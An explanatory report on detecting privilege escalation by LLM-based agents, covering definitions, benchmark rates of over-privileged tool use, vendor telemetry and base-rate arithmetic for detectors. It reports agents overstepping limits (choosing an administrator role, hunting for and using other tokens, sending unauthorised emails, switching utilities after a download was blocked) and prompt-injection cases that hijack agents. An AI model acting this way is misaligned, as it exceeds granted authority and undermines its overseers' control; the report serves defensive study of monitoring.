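# Detecting privilege escalation by software agents: base rates, behavioural baselines and access control

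## What counts as privilege escalation by a software agent?

In computer security, a privilege is the authority to perform an action on a resource, such as reading a file or changing another user's role. Privilege escalation means gaining or using authority beyond what was granted or what the task needs. The term first applied to human intruders and faulty programs, but it now also covers software agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own actions. Today's agents usually use a large language model to choose those actions.

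Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a post about its coding agent, describes one such incident at the company. A user asked Claude, the model that drives the agent, to set up read-only access to billing data in a cloud account. Claude picked a role with full administrative control over the account. A permission classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action before it runs by judging it against the user's request, blocked the role assignment. Anthropic mentions no attacker, and Claude was working on the task the user had set.

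Anthropic does not say whose account the role was for, and the kind of escalation depends on that. If it was for Claude's own account, the agent was about to acquire rights it had never held. If it was for a colleague's, the agent already had the right to assign roles and was using it to grant far more access than anyone had asked for.

### Identities, credentials, roles and tools

Computer systems attach permissions to identities. An identity is a named account, and it need not belong to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-human identity" for the accounts of services, workloads and agents. A credential is proof of an identity, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password). A role is a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to an identity together.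 A tool is a function that the agent can call to reach something outside the model, such as a mailbox or a database. The model writes the call and its arguments, the surrounding software runs it with some credential, and the result returns to the model.

Authentication establishes which identity is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that identity is allowed to make it. An agent can pass both checks and still do something nobody wanted, because credentials contain very little information about the purpose of a request. A static key works for whoever holds it, so a service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. Newer tokens have scopes, such as permission to send email, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, an ordinary scope does not specify the recipient or the task.

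### Gaining, borrowing and overusing authority

Privilege escalation, in the textbook sense, means gaining rights that nobody granted. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines it as the techniques an adversary uses to gain higher-level permissions. The web-security foundation OWASP distinguishes two directions in its guide *Testing for Privilege escalation*. Vertical escalation gives access to the resources of a more privileged account, such as an administrator's. Horizontal escalation gives access to those of a similar account, as when one customer of an online bank opens another customer's records. An agent escalates vertically if it gives itself an administrator role, which MITRE's *Account Manipulation* lists among the things intruders do with cloud accounts. It escalates horizontally if it logs in with a token that belongs to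 another team's agent.

An agent can also escalate its privileges by getting another program to use its rights on the agent's behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

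According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for each file. Making the compiler refuse every file in the system directory would not work, because some users may legitimately write there. Nor would a list of sensitive names, which would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file.

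The same arrangement occurs with agents, except that the bad request can arrive as ordinary text. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user tells an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a line requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) installed a search agent with hidden instructions in a system where agents broadcast messages to one another. Whenever a user ran a search, the search agent, which had no access to the front door lock, sent out a request to unlock it, and the trusted smart-lock agent complied.

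The remaining case is an agent that uses its own granted rights beyond its task, without acquiring or borrowing any others. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple calendar question. The agent could answer it with a narrow calendar-reading tool, but may pick a workspace-wide tool that also opens emails and files. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase) and tried to delete a batch of them from the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. In older security terminology, this would have been called misuse or error. It matters more with agents because developers tend to give them broad credentials at the start, before anyone knows which tools the work will require.

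### The minimal set of actions

Ji and colleagues offer a definition that covers all of this. Let *q* be the user's request and Θ the set of all actions that agents can take, counting both tool calls and messages to other agents, each with its arguments. Let *T_q* ⊆ Θ be the minimal set of actions required to fulfil *q*. An agent escalates privilege whenever it takes an action τ ∉ *T_q*.

The definition covers the billing incident because it treats arguments as part of the action. Assigning the billing-reader role is in *T_q*, but the same call with the administrator role is not. The payment in the invoice example is also outside *T_q*, since summarising an invoice doesn't require paying it. However, the definition is very strict and, read literally, counts a redundant file listing as an escalation. It also relies on a single minimal set, but many requests have several equally minimal solutions.

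The larger problem is identifying *T_q*. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that it is supplied by an imagined source that always gives the right answer, and they concede that defenders often do not know the set in advance. An audit log typically records the actor, action, resource and outcome, but not what the request required. An investigator could try to reconstruct the set afterwards, but would have to know what the user meant, and a request such as "clean up old branches" may not make that clear.

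Ordinary logs do not reliably show which task an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove this for any log that omits the delegation, meaning the grant of authority under which the agent acted. Suppose a user has given one agent two jobs, to summarise a contract and to write to a supplier. The log shows the agent reading the contract and then messaging the supplier. The entries are the same whether the agent read the contract for the summary, as intended, or to tell the supplier what was in it. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that stamps each call with its delegation as it happens, which would identify the job. They state that the stamp does not reveal whether the action was intended.

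Detecting escalation therefore requires a stand-in for *T_q*. Yang and colleagues build one in the laboratory. Each of their scenarios offers three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and two language models and then human reviewers check that each tool can complete the task alone. A choice is over-privileged if the agent takes a higher-privilege tool before ruling out every sufficient lower-privilege one. This works because the experimenters wrote the tools; in a company's production systems, there is no guarantee that each tool can complete the task alone. Anthropic's permission classifier estimates what the user authorised from the user's messages. Ji and colleagues' own enforcement system, SEAgent, applies fixed rules to flows of information between labelled tools.

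### Hard cases

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and started searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Suppose an agent does this, finds a token that works and uses it to finish its assigned job. If its own credential could never have completed the job, using the found token was arguably necessary, so the action falls inside *T_q* and passes the test of need. It fails the test of grant, because whoever issued the token issued it for something else. The test of grant gives the better answer here, because the test of need would excuse any unauthorised access that the job required. Escalation therefore has to include authority beyond the grant as well as authority beyond the need, and either one is sufficient.

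Unusual behaviour can be evidence of privilege escalation, but it is not part of the definition. For example, an administrator's agent might reset passwords all year and then, one weekend, create forty accounts and give each a temporary administrator role because the administrator has asked it to prepare a migration. Although the agent has never done anything like this before, it has permission for every action and the request requires all of them, so no escalation has occurred.

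Two agents can also combine their permissions to do something neither could do alone. For example, one can read customer records but cannot reach the internet, and the other can send email anywhere but cannot see the records. The first passes a file to the second, which sends it out. Ji and colleagues call the same pattern between phone apps collusion. Each tool call is within the caller's permissions, so checking calls one at a time does not reveal the problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general phenomenon semantic privilege escalation, meaning a sequence of individually authorised calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. The minimal-set definition can still catch the transfer, since messages between agents count as actions and the user's request did not need this one. The definition is harder to apply to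 a subtler case that Surapani and colleagues raise, in which an assistant legitimately consults a calendar, a mailbox and a contact list and infers a relationship that no single source disclosed. Every call is necessary, but the assistant ends up knowing more than the task required.

### What each kind leaves in the log

Gaining rights is the easiest form of escalation to detect, provided the rights are granted through the system's own mechanisms. In Amazon's cloud, MITRE recommends monitoring the activity log for PassRole and AssumeRole, the operations that pass a role to a service or assume one. Palo Alto Networks' *A cloud identity had escalated its permissions* documents a commercial alert that fires when a cloud identity's permissions change, and rates its severity "Informational". The low rating makes sense because administrators routinely change permissions. If the billing assignment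 had gone through, it would have left the same type of log entry as the assignment the user wanted, with a different role name. An agent that finds and uses a working token changes no permissions and leaves only a record of a valid login under someone else's identity.

When an agent acts as a confused deputy, the log records the action under the wrong name. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes one agent delegating a task to another, which then calls an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent initiated it. The problem is worst when an agent uses a person's own credential. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), every downstream log then looks exactly as it would if the person had acted.

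When an agent does more than it was asked to do but stays within its granted rights, its actions look like ordinary permitted use. The identity is correct, the credential is valid and each action is on the allowed list. Detecting the overuse requires comparing the actions with what the agent was asked to do, and the service that writes the log usually doesn't have that information.

### Causes

An agent can take the same forbidden action for different reasons. Anthropic lists four, and says it tuned its classifier mainly to the first two. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what it is acting on. One agent, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else. In prompt injection,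 instructions planted in a web page or an email hijack the agent. Finally, a model might pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, although it evaluates every model for it. A person can also deliberately misuse an agent. In a smart-home test by Ji and colleagues, a guest tries to persuade the owner's agent to open the front door.

Researchers studying escalation have tended to assume an attacker. Ji and colleagues work on the assumption that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them. This keeps their problem manageable, but it excludes much of what Anthropic found in its own incident log, including deleted branches and attempted changes to a production database, which the company attributes to overeagerness. A detector designed only to find signs of attack would miss these incidents.

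### Counting hits and false alarms

Four quantities describe how well a detector separates escalations from legitimate work. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 1,000 actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate actions | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are escalations, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of escalations that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Some sources, including Anthropic, instead report the false-negative rate, which is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the detector flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the same 38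 false alarms, but the false-positive rate is a share of legitimate actions and precision is a share of alerts. A detector that flags only 4% of legitimate actions can therefore still be wrong in nearly half its alerts. These quantities will generally differ if they are computed over whole sessions instead of single actions.

Every number in the table depends on how the actions were sorted into escalations and legitimate work, so disagreements about the definition change the scores. Suppose that ten of the 38 false alarms were agents finishing their jobs with tokens they had found, and that the reviewers had applied only the test of need. Under the test of grant, those ten count as escalations. The detector still raises the same 78 alerts, but recall rises to 50 of 60, or 83%, the false-positive rate falls to 28 of 940, or 3%, and precision rises from 51% to 64%.

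## How often do agents use more privilege than a task needs?

The 5% base rate in the example above was invented, and measured rates vary widely. In laboratory tests, agents choose a more powerful tool than they need in anywhere from under 2% to about 65% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. Serious unauthorised actions in real use seem to be much rarer, though the few published figures measure different things.

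### ToolPrivBench

Yang and colleagues' ToolPrivBench (June 2026) directly measures which tools agents choose. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools, any of which can complete the task; three are lower-privilege and three are higher-privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one scenario in full. A user asks the agent to change an employee's reporting manager. The lower-privilege tools make the change through the normal HR workflow, with its checks and audit log. Of the three higher-privilege tools, one writes straight to the employee database, one forces the change through an IT management console, and one uses master credentials to update every company directory at once.

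Yang and colleagues simulate the tools and give the agent up to five turns. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a notice that the HR system is down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The agent can retry, try another tool, switch to a higher-privilege one or stop. A run counts as over-privileged only if the agent turns to a higher-privilege tool before it has tried each of the three lower-privilege tools at least once.

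Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool than the task needed in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates came from two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models overreached most often by using administrator rights or skipping a validation or approval step, and less often by extending an action to more users or systems than the task involved. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, used a higher-privilege tool in 42.4% of the scenarios about administrator rights and 45.7% of those about skipped checks, but in 13.1% of those about wider scope.

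GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool than it needed in 53 scenarios, or 9.7%, and more than nine in ten of those cases followed at least one error. It chose such a tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors lower a model's confidence that the low-privilege tools can do the job. The test's design may also explain part of the increase after failures. An agent starts with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools. If it never retries a failed tool, then after two low-privilege tools fail it has one low-privilege tool left and all three high-privilege ones.

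Parkinson and colleagues tested the effect of failures by switching them off, but only for the three models small enough to run on a laptop. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with an over-privileged rate of 56.6% with them. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved the same with and without failures.

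### Telling the agent what each tool can do

An agent might pick a powerful tool because it can't tell which tools are powerful. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues ran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026, for 27,456 runs in total. In one condition, they added a short note to each tool's description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced the notes, so the models could ignore them.

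The notes lowered the rate of over-privileged selection on seven of the eight models, by as much as 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B. The eighth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, started at 1.5% and had little room to improve. Notes of the same format about response times did not lower the rate on any model, and raised it by 12.1 points on DeepSeek-v3.2, so extra text alone does not explain the reduction.

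But ToolPrivBench doesn't count the use of a higher-privilege tool after the agent has tried all three lower-privilege tools, even though each of those would work on a second call. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted every run in which the agent used a higher-privilege tool at any point. The table gives both measures as percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Before trying all three lower-privilege tools: no note | With note | At any point: no note | With note |
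|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 70.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 77.2 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 62.9 | 71.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

For several models, the notes mostly delayed escalation. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without notes tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a higher-privilege one. With notes, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and then switched to the same higher-privilege tool. It retried the first ordinary tool only when the notes came with an instruction to use minimal permissions and retry at the same level, and the retry succeeded. Across all scenarios, the notes and instruction together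 raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without any higher-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. It still used a higher-privilege tool in 39.3% of tasks.

The rate depends heavily on the choice of cut-off. Kimi K2.5 overreaches in 18% of scenarios by one count and 87% by the other. Neither count is clearly right. The later escalations were avoidable, but an agent that has seen three tools fail doesn't know that a retry would work. The most cautious response is to stop and tell the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did this, and as a result it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

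Repeating the benchmark can also change a model's score. Parkinson and colleagues found the same ranking as Yang and colleagues for the five larger models, but measured a rate of 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 55.9% in the original study. The two studies used different decoding settings, tool order and serving software. In the follow-up, Llama also often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the run before it could escalate. The studies also differ on how much rates vary by field. Yang and colleagues found high rates in cloud infrastructure tasks and suggested that models are more careful in regulated fields such as healthcare. In the follow-up, the average over eight models ranged only from 24% in healthcare to 32% in media.

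### Vague requests

Agents also overreach when nothing fails. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. Its agents work through skills, which are written guides to one kind of task that also set out what the agent may do. In the first test, the model reads a request and picks one of 20 skills. In the second, it receives a skill's full document and picks tools from a list of 56 to 62. Each skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, which the model does not see. The broader options are often more convenient because they need fewer details, such as a folder name.

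The models failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the 600 requests in the first test and 45.2% to 66.6% of the 1,543 in the second. These failures include empty or unreadable answers. Excluding those answers, the over-privileged share in the second test was 43.8% to 61.2%. This measure is still broad because Li and colleagues count any tool outside the minimal set as over-privileged, whatever its level. Adding an unnecessary read-only tool counts the same as picking a bulk-delete tool.

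The wording of the request mattered more than the choice of model. Models picked the wrong skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, and in 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording implied a broader scope than the user needed. Li and colleagues argue that real requests are usually vague in this way. That's plausible, but they constructed the requests themselves, so the overall failure rate depends on how many vague ones they chose to include.

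Coding agents also take actions that their tasks don't require. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions nobody had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files. The study covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and about 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. It overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when Qu and colleagues removed that statement. A test that states the limits may therefore measure whether an agent can follow them, whereas users often leave the agent to infer them.

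### From test rates to base rates

None of these percentages is a base rate for agents in real use. Results depend heavily on the test; for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more privilege than needed in 1.5% of scenarios in the ToolPrivBench follow-up and in 56.0% of requests in the second FORTIS test.

ToolPrivBench gives agents many more opportunities to overreach than ordinary work would. Every scenario includes three high-privilege tools that are sufficient for the task, and every lower-privilege tool fails on its first call. Yang and colleagues also chose subject areas where high-privilege tools are common and dropped areas such as music and sport, where most tools are low-risk. These choices are sensible for comparing models, since a test in which no model overreached couldn't distinguish between them, but they inflate the rate. As an invented example, suppose the lower-privilege tools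 failed in only 2% of real tasks. Using Qwen3-8B's rates from the follow-up, the expected share of over-privileged tasks would be 0.98 × 8.1% + 0.02 × 56.6%, or about 9%. That is less than a sixth of the rate when every task includes failures, and it still assumes that three powerful tools are available each time.

Over-privileged actions are usually harmless. If an agent updates an employee's manager by writing directly to the database, the record ends up correct, but the change skips a validation step and leaves no audit entry, and a mistake could have done more damage. Training against harmful behaviour also does little to improve tool choice. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an existing method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests. Refusals on a separate safety test rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but over-privileged tool use also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%.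 Training aimed at privilege itself worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests.

### Alerts on customers' computers

The security company Sophos sells software that monitors customers' computers for suspicious behaviour. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week of real use on Windows machines in June 2026. During that week, rules written to catch intruders blocked actions by coding agents. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocking hits concerned access to credentials and 28.8% concerned running suspicious commands or programs. Other rules record behaviour without blocking it, and their hits mostly concerned evading defences (38.5%) and communicating with outside servers (34.0%).

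Many of the actions had innocent explanations. An add-on that lets Claude Code control a browser used a Windows command to decrypt stored browser data. Password-stealing software does the same, and Sophos has a rule to block it, but the company judged this case "almost certainly benign". In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows certificate utility that intruders often use for downloads. Sophos's software blocked it. The agent tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a second utility that intruders also favour, which the software blocked too. Sophos points out that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Coding agents now do this routinely, so it is now a weaker sign of attack.

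Sophos could not confirm why the coding agent Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, where it would run at every login. Sophos also argues that some of these actions are risky whoever takes them, and that the rules should keep flagging them.

The Sophos data do not show a rate of escalation or even of false alarms. The 56.2% is a share of blocking hits, and Sophos does not report how many hits there were, how many machines were running agents, or how many actions those agents took. Its percentages for the main blocking categories could fit a total as small as 73 hits. The data come from one vendor and concern its own product, and Sophos calls them a first pass.

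### Published figures from real use

A few companies have published figures that can be turned into rates, but the denominators differ. Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in which a permission classifier made the decisions. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower, but Anthropic does not give the number flagged or the total.

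Anthropic also reports that Gusto, a payroll software company that uses the classifier, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Ordinary sessions are a more useful denominator, but the numerator depends on the classifier's decisions, so it includes legitimate actions blocked by mistake and leaves out escalations that the classifier allowed.

The largest sample comes from OpenAI, which monitors its own employees' coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor flags misaligned behaviour in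 general, so some alerts may have nothing to do with privilege. It could also miss cases. OpenAI says it flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this does not show whether it catches incidents that nobody noticed.

Security evaluations give both higher and lower figures, but they are a poor guide to office work because the agents are often trying to break into something. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a fictional hacking scenario 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, 10 of the runs (8%) contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations for unauthorised access to real systems and found three incidents, about one in 47,000. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude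 Cyber Incident* reports that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. The rates differ so much partly because the Institute counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic was looking for break-ins.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also describe this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 notes an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operates a computer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a related report, which describes how the same model sent unauthorised emails in "rare instances" and aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal trials. Acquiring the tokens is privilege escalation in the strict sense, and it happened in real work. But "rare" doesn't give a base rate, since it could mean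 one session in a hundred or one in a million.

The most alarming numbers come from surveys, which count organisations that have had at least one incident. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 49.8% of more than 380 respondents in research by the security company Salt Labs had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action by an agent in the previous year. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 65% of companies in a survey for another security company, Cequence, had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. These figures are compatible with a tiny rate per action. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a year, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being unauthorised, the probability of at least one incident in the year is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or about 63%.

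Incident counts have no denominator, so they can't give a rate. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected their systems, in some cases by using exposed credentials. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that by May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. These counts show that serious cases happen, but they would rise as more agents came into use, even if each agent became safer.

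### The problem for a detector

The base rate depends on what the detector is meant to catch. Any unnecessary use of a powerful tool may be fairly common, perhaps several in every hundred tasks for a weaker model with broad tools. OpenAI's alerts and Anthropic's transcript search suggest that harmful escalation is much rarer, closer to one in tens of thousands, though that figure is very uncertain.

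Harmless overreach makes harmful overreach harder to detect because the two can look identical in the log. An agent might run the same command to decrypt browser data because its user wants a website tested or because it is following instructions on a malicious page. If the first case is thousands of times more common than the second, a rule that flags the command will have very low precision, even if it catches every attack.

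## Why are most alerts false when escalation is rare?

A detector's precision depends on how common escalation is, as well as on how good the detector is. Bayes' theorem, a rule for reasoning from evidence back to its cause, gives the exact relation. Here the evidence is an alert, and the cause is either an escalation or a legitimate action that looked like one.

### Deriving precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, and suppose agents take *N* actions. Of these, *bN* are escalations, and the detector flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* actions are legitimate, and the detector flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is true alerts divided by all alerts. *N* cancels, which leaves:

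precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The relation is simpler in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of one in five, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. Dividing true alerts by false ones gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × (recall / false-positive rate)

The prior odds, *b* / (1 − *b*), are the odds that an action is an escalation before anyone knows whether the detector flagged it. The posterior odds are the odds once the detector has flagged it. In the table in the first section, the base rate was 5%, so the prior odds were 1 to 19. Recall was 80% and the false-positive rate was 4%, a ratio of 20. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 20 to 19, which is the same 51% precision we calculated from the counts.

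### An invented fleet

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs 200 agents and each takes 5,000 actions a day, or a million altogether. Twenty of those actions are escalations, a base rate of 0.002%. The company's detector is much better than the one in the first section, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Each day the detector catches 18 of the 20 escalations and also flags 0.1% of the 999,980 legitimate actions, or about 1,000. Its precision is therefore about 18 in 1,018, or 1.8%. An alert is strong evidence of escalation, because it multiplies the prior odds by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. But the prior odds are only about 1 to 50,000, so the posterior odds are still about 1 to 56.

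The next table applies the same detector to a million actions at different base rates.

| Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 950 | 97.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.002% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all actions are legitimate in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer escalations to find.

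Even if the detector caught all 20 escalations, its precision would rise only to 2.0%. To reach 50% precision while still catching 18 escalations a day, it could raise only 18 false alerts, which requires a false-positive rate near 0.0018%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the detector's usefulness, because a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.998% of the time, compared with the detector's 99.9%.

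It is also hard to show that a detector has such a low false-positive rate. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a detector that sets traps for hijacked agents. To check for false alarms, its developers used the 97 ordinary user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work. They ran each task five times with no attacks, for a total of 485 runs. Even if none of these raised a false alarm, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 0.8% of runs. To bring the upper limit down to 0.0018%, the developers would need more than 200,000 legitimate cases in a row without an error. One test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had only 23 independent legitimate cases for setting the alarm threshold. The monitor's measured false-positive rate was zero, but 23 cases were too few to guarantee a rate even below 10%, so the system did not set a threshold.

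### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, studied software that searches computer logs for intruders. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging evidence without considering how rare its cause is. Axelsson's well-known example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same base rate as in the fleet. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

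He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate was therefore 20 records in a million, or 0.002%. He grouped the records into "events" of ten, so the site had 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% would be real. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the site would have about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of 2%. Axelsson concluded that an effective detector needs a false-alarm rate no higher than about 1 in 100,000, and that this rate limits a detector's usefulness more than recall does.

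In the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors, including every one he compared that looked for statistically unusual behaviour, had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Three others came close, so he did not claim that the requirement was unattainable. He also doubted some of the best results. In a large test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, the attacks varied between the training and test data, but he suspected that the ordinary traffic did not. If so, the test would not have shown how the detectors reacted to unfamiliar legitimate activity.

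The arithmetic is sound, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on several assumptions. One is that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Axelsson had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. The other assumptions are about what counts as one case, whether errors are independent and how rare attacks are.

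### Counting actions or sessions

Axelsson admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records. Detectors differ in how much data they need to recognise an intrusion, so he thought a fuller study would vary the unit by detector and attack. Published results sometimes omit the unit. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) cites a study that reported false-alarm rates of 4% and 14% without making clear whether these were percentages of network packets, sessions or something else.

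Counting false positives per session instead of per action makes a large difference for agents. Suppose that each session in the invented fleet lasts 200 actions, so there are 5,000 sessions a day. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that a legitimate session contains no false alert is 0.999^200, or 82%. The detector therefore flags 18% of legitimate sessions but only 0.1% of legitimate actions, and its developer could truthfully report either figure as the false-positive rate.

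The base rate also depends on the unit. If the 20 escalations occur in 20 different sessions, 0.4% of sessions contain one, which is 200 times the rate per action. The false-positive rate also rises, by a factor of 181, so precision is about 2.0%. Counting by session therefore barely changes precision, as long as both rates use the same unit. Combining the 0.4% base rate for sessions with the 0.1% false-positive rate for actions would wrongly give a precision of 78%.

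When escalations come in groups, as Axelsson assumed for intrusions, counting by session gives different results from counting by action. Suppose all 20 escalations occur in two hijacked sessions, ten in each. The detector will almost certainly flag both sessions, so its recall per session is close to 100%. But it also flags about 900 legitimate sessions, so only 0.2% of flagged sessions are hijacked. Counted by action, 1.8% of alerts are still real.

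A long attack can also help the defender. Axelsson noted that someone using a stolen account might leave traces in many more than ten records. A detector that weighed the whole session could require several suspicious actions before alerting, so it would raise fewer false alarms than one that reacts to any single action.

### When errors cluster

In practice, errors within a session are correlated, because the actions share a user, a task and a set of tools. If an unusual but legitimate task triggers one false alert, it will probably trigger more. A thousand false alerts in the fleet could come from a thousand sessions, one in each, or from every action in just five sessions.

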